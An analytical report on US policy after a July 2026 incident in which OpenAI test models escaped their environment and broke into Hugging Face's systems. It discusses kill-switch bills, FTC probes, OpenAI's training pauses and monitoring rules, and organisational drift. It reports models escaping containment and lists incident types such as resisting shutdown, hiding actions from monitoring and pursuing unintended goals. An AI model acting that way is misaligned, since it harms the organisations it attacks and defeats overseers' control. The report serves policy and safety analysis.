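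The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million of computing to develop it. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to be able to cut off users or shut the system down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a company to restrict or shut down the system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

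The bill covers four kinds of incident:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million of damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

All four count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The exclusion is sensible because companies would otherwise have to report many of their own tests for bad behaviour. But the July incident began in a test, and Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency powers. A government lawyer could argue that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing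 in a controlled environment, which the models had left. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so it is uncertain whether the powers would apply in the case its sponsors cited. The early draft date helps explain the mismatch, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still reported the same exclusion in late November.

Branch (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, a 30 July piece for the campaign group Public Citizen, that the incident had not yet led to significant oversight by Congress. Branch called for immediate hearings and urged lawmakers to obtain OpenAI's technical findings. Congress had held a hearing after the espionage case. A House committee wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in November 2025 to request testimony and held the hearing the next month,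 but no rule followed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that by September Amodei had said the industry must slow down, and that two other heads of the largest AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, had agreed. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, but senators of both parties expected none to pass soon. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." According to Mark (2026), in *AI kill switch bill is dead*, the Republican senator John Kennedy then tried to pass a kill switch bill quickly, which requires every senator's consent, and a fellow Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it. The House left for seven weeks of campaigning the same week.

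The title of Mark's article is premature, because the House bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wanted to pass it before the new Congress met in January. House Democrats, who were about to take control of the chamber, had already chosen him for their fourth-ranking post.

A dispute over state law hindered a broader bill. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated the day after OpenAI's disclosure, concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu rejects any federal law that would stop states from going further. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline in November that would let stricter state laws stand, but had not yet published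 the new text.

Anthropic circulated its own confidential draft of an AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

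The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act without waiting for Congress. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency had opened an investigation that summer and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. In October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies have to answer, but a subpoena does not change how they test models. The investigation would become corrective policy only if it ended in an order or a penalty.

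By 5 December 2026, the July incident had produced no corrective policy in the United States. Most Americans were already worried about AI before July, so public calm is a poor explanation. One senator's objection, an election and an unresolved dispute over state law explain the delay more directly. The lack of new rules is therefore weak evidence that familiarity with AI prevents a response.

### Alarm and hype

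People disagreed about what the incident showed. Kahn and Forlini collected alarmed reactions the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, stressed that the attack was unintended, ran without human involvement, and did real harm. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called it a clear warning shot. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, thought the incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but it came only months after Mythos, and officials now had several pieces of evidence pointing the same way. If so, repeated incidents were making officials more concerned, not more used to them.

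In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, on the legal site Lawfare, Klonick (2026) argues that the alarm gave OpenAI too much credit. The company had lowered its models' safeguards for the test and then failed to contain the models, yet its disclosure presented the failure as a sign of how capable they were. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly called the disclosure publicity first and an admission of fault second.

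Klonick worries that exaggerated fear leads to the wrong law. A kill switch is meant for a machine too powerful to contain, but in the July incident a company tested dangerous abilities with no outside oversight, no duty to report beforehand and no clear liability to the companies it harmed. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for testing and liability for damage to others. A poor first law would be hard to undo, as with the rules that filled websites with cookie notices.

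Later evidence supports much of Klonick's account. OpenAI's own technical review found that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that models were getting out of their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). But carelessness explains only part of what happened, since a weaker model could not have done the same damage even with poor containment. Anthropic and Meta have also revealed cases in which models under evaluation reached real organizations' systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

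The two camps disagree more about the size of the danger than about rules. Casar and Klonick both want mandatory incident reports and outside checks. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that by late August OpenAI was also calling the incident a warning shot to the world. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

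Familiarity with AI companies' publicity may have mattered here. Kahn and Forlini note that the companies had warned about their own products so often that many people took the warnings for marketing. Anyone who thought so, including people who had never used the products, would also discount a real incident when the company responsible described it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI changed its practices within a month. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced it had paused some training and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, on hold. It was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company tightened the isolation of its test environments and expanded its use of AI models to monitor other models. It expected the added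 monitoring to raise the computing cost of some training by about 20%. The new system had to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff had to stop the run if they could not rule out a problem within another 30 minutes.

OpenAI told reporters that these rules were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It also had an unreleased model, Astra, which it said had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had found that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own Preparedness Framework, which committed it to pausing at that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

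OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause after the August rules. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since then OpenAI has run its most advanced training without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The second pause could mean that monitoring had improved or that containment was still poor, and outsiders can't tell which. OpenAI can relax these measures whenever it likes, so they are not corrective policy.

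### Habituation inside the companies

The more direct question about the July incident is whether OpenAI's staff and managers had grown used to AI, since it could have happened without the public doing so. Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms behind the normalization of deviance, drawn from the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and look for each one in AI companies. The last column of the table adds information made public after July.

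| Mechanism | Historical example | Evidence they cite for AI | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule kept slipping, so engineers had to prove a launch unsafe | Rivalry among companies and between the United States and China | Executives reportedly said tests had to go ahead quickly |
| False assurance from prior success | Shuttles kept returning despite damaged seals | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety | OpenAI saw escapes in late May and let the test continue |
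| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults without reporting them | Safety researchers resigned, saying products came first | Two employees' warnings did reach executives |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did certification work for the aviation regulator | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety evaluations | No outside body oversaw the test |

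*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the late May observation, citing OpenAI's technical report. This observation is the closest match to Vaughan's idea, because a model that gets out of its test environment breaks the rule the environment exists to enforce, and the company carried on. But this happened over a few weeks, while NASA came to accept damaged seals over years. OpenAI's staff may also have let the test run for reasons unrelated to earlier harmless escapes.

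The employees' warnings fit the theory only partly. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* story from 29 September, which reported that two employees had emailed top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. That is production pressure, but the information was not lost between departments. If the account is right, the executives knew of the concern and put the schedule first.

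Barkett and colleagues contrast their theory with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh the downsides of breaking safety norms against the benefits. Fines can deter such managers, but they do little to deter those who sincerely believe the system is safe. Those managers need to hear from safety staff who don't report to the people trying to meet a deadline. The published emails are too brief to show whether OpenAI's executives dismissed the danger or knowingly accepted it.

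The paper includes substantial caveats. It uses the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Full evidence of drift usually appears only after a failure. Engineers can measure the wear on a seal, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. AI companies also employ many people who worry about this problem, more than NASA and Boeing did. The paper also partly merges companies with governments, though they face different incentives.

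One suggested test is whether companies change their safety policies after new safety findings or after rivals' moves, and the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's August rules followed an accident and a worrying evaluation, which suggests the company was learning from safety findings. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. This suggests that competition influenced the change, although Anthropic says its commitment to safe development has not changed. Two revisions are far too few to answer the question. Researchers could also study the accounts of former staff, but people who resign over safety are likely to be the most critical.

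### Reporting, investigators and thresholds

Incident reporting works best where the law requires it. California makes companies that test driverless cars report their collisions and the miles they drive, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these records with the AI Incident Database, where reports on driverless cars had an average delay of 170 days. There is no record of how much deepfake tools are used, so the paper estimated it from how many programmers had marked eight of them as favourites on a code-sharing site.

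The paper proposes that expert panels declare which phase a type of incident has reached, as health agencies do with epidemics. The phases run from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to endemic, or routine, harm. Governments could attach measures such as audits to each phase. This might counteract habituation, because a harm would keep its official label after journalists stopped writing about it. So far the scheme is only a proposal, with trial runs on driverless cars and deepfake fraud.

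Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. In May OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it would comply with that law and with the European Union's code of practice. Neither set of rules clearly covered the July incident. California's law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and Constantin reports that the European rules may not cover the unreleased model involved. The public learned of the break-in from the victim, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. If OpenAI had faced a 15-day reporting deadline that covered tests, officials would have heard about the late May escapes by mid-June.

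No independent body investigates AI accidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. OpenAI investigated itself, with outside advisers and oversight from its own safety committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published its report 36 days after admitting responsibility. The report was frank about missed warnings, but journalists made the employees' emails public a month later. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's inquiry probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, so a public investigator would need a large budget as well as access to company records.

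After the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, outside investigators published reports on it. Richards and colleagues cite a researcher who used these reports to identify 24 separate sources of risk, some technical and others organizational or cultural. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no such reports. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, but its inquiry concerns whether they treated consumers unfairly, and it has no duty to publish lessons for engineers.

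Thresholds that companies set in advance have the best record of the three, though it rests on one case. OpenAI had promised to pause if a model reached the "Critical" level, and it did so when Astra reached that level, without waiting for an accident or public alarm. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged whether Astra met it and decided how long to pause. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework that contained the promise. The threshold was based on what a model could do, so it did not stop the company from continuing a test in late May while models were escaping from the test.

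Barkett and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold, under which developers would move to the next stage of deployment only with positive evidence that it was safe, and someone independent of the release schedule could stop them. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. It now reviews a model before letting staff use it and again before release, and prepares written safety arguments backed by evidence, but its own staff still decide whether to proceed. Anthropic's leaked bill would have put the burden of proof on the government rather than on developers.
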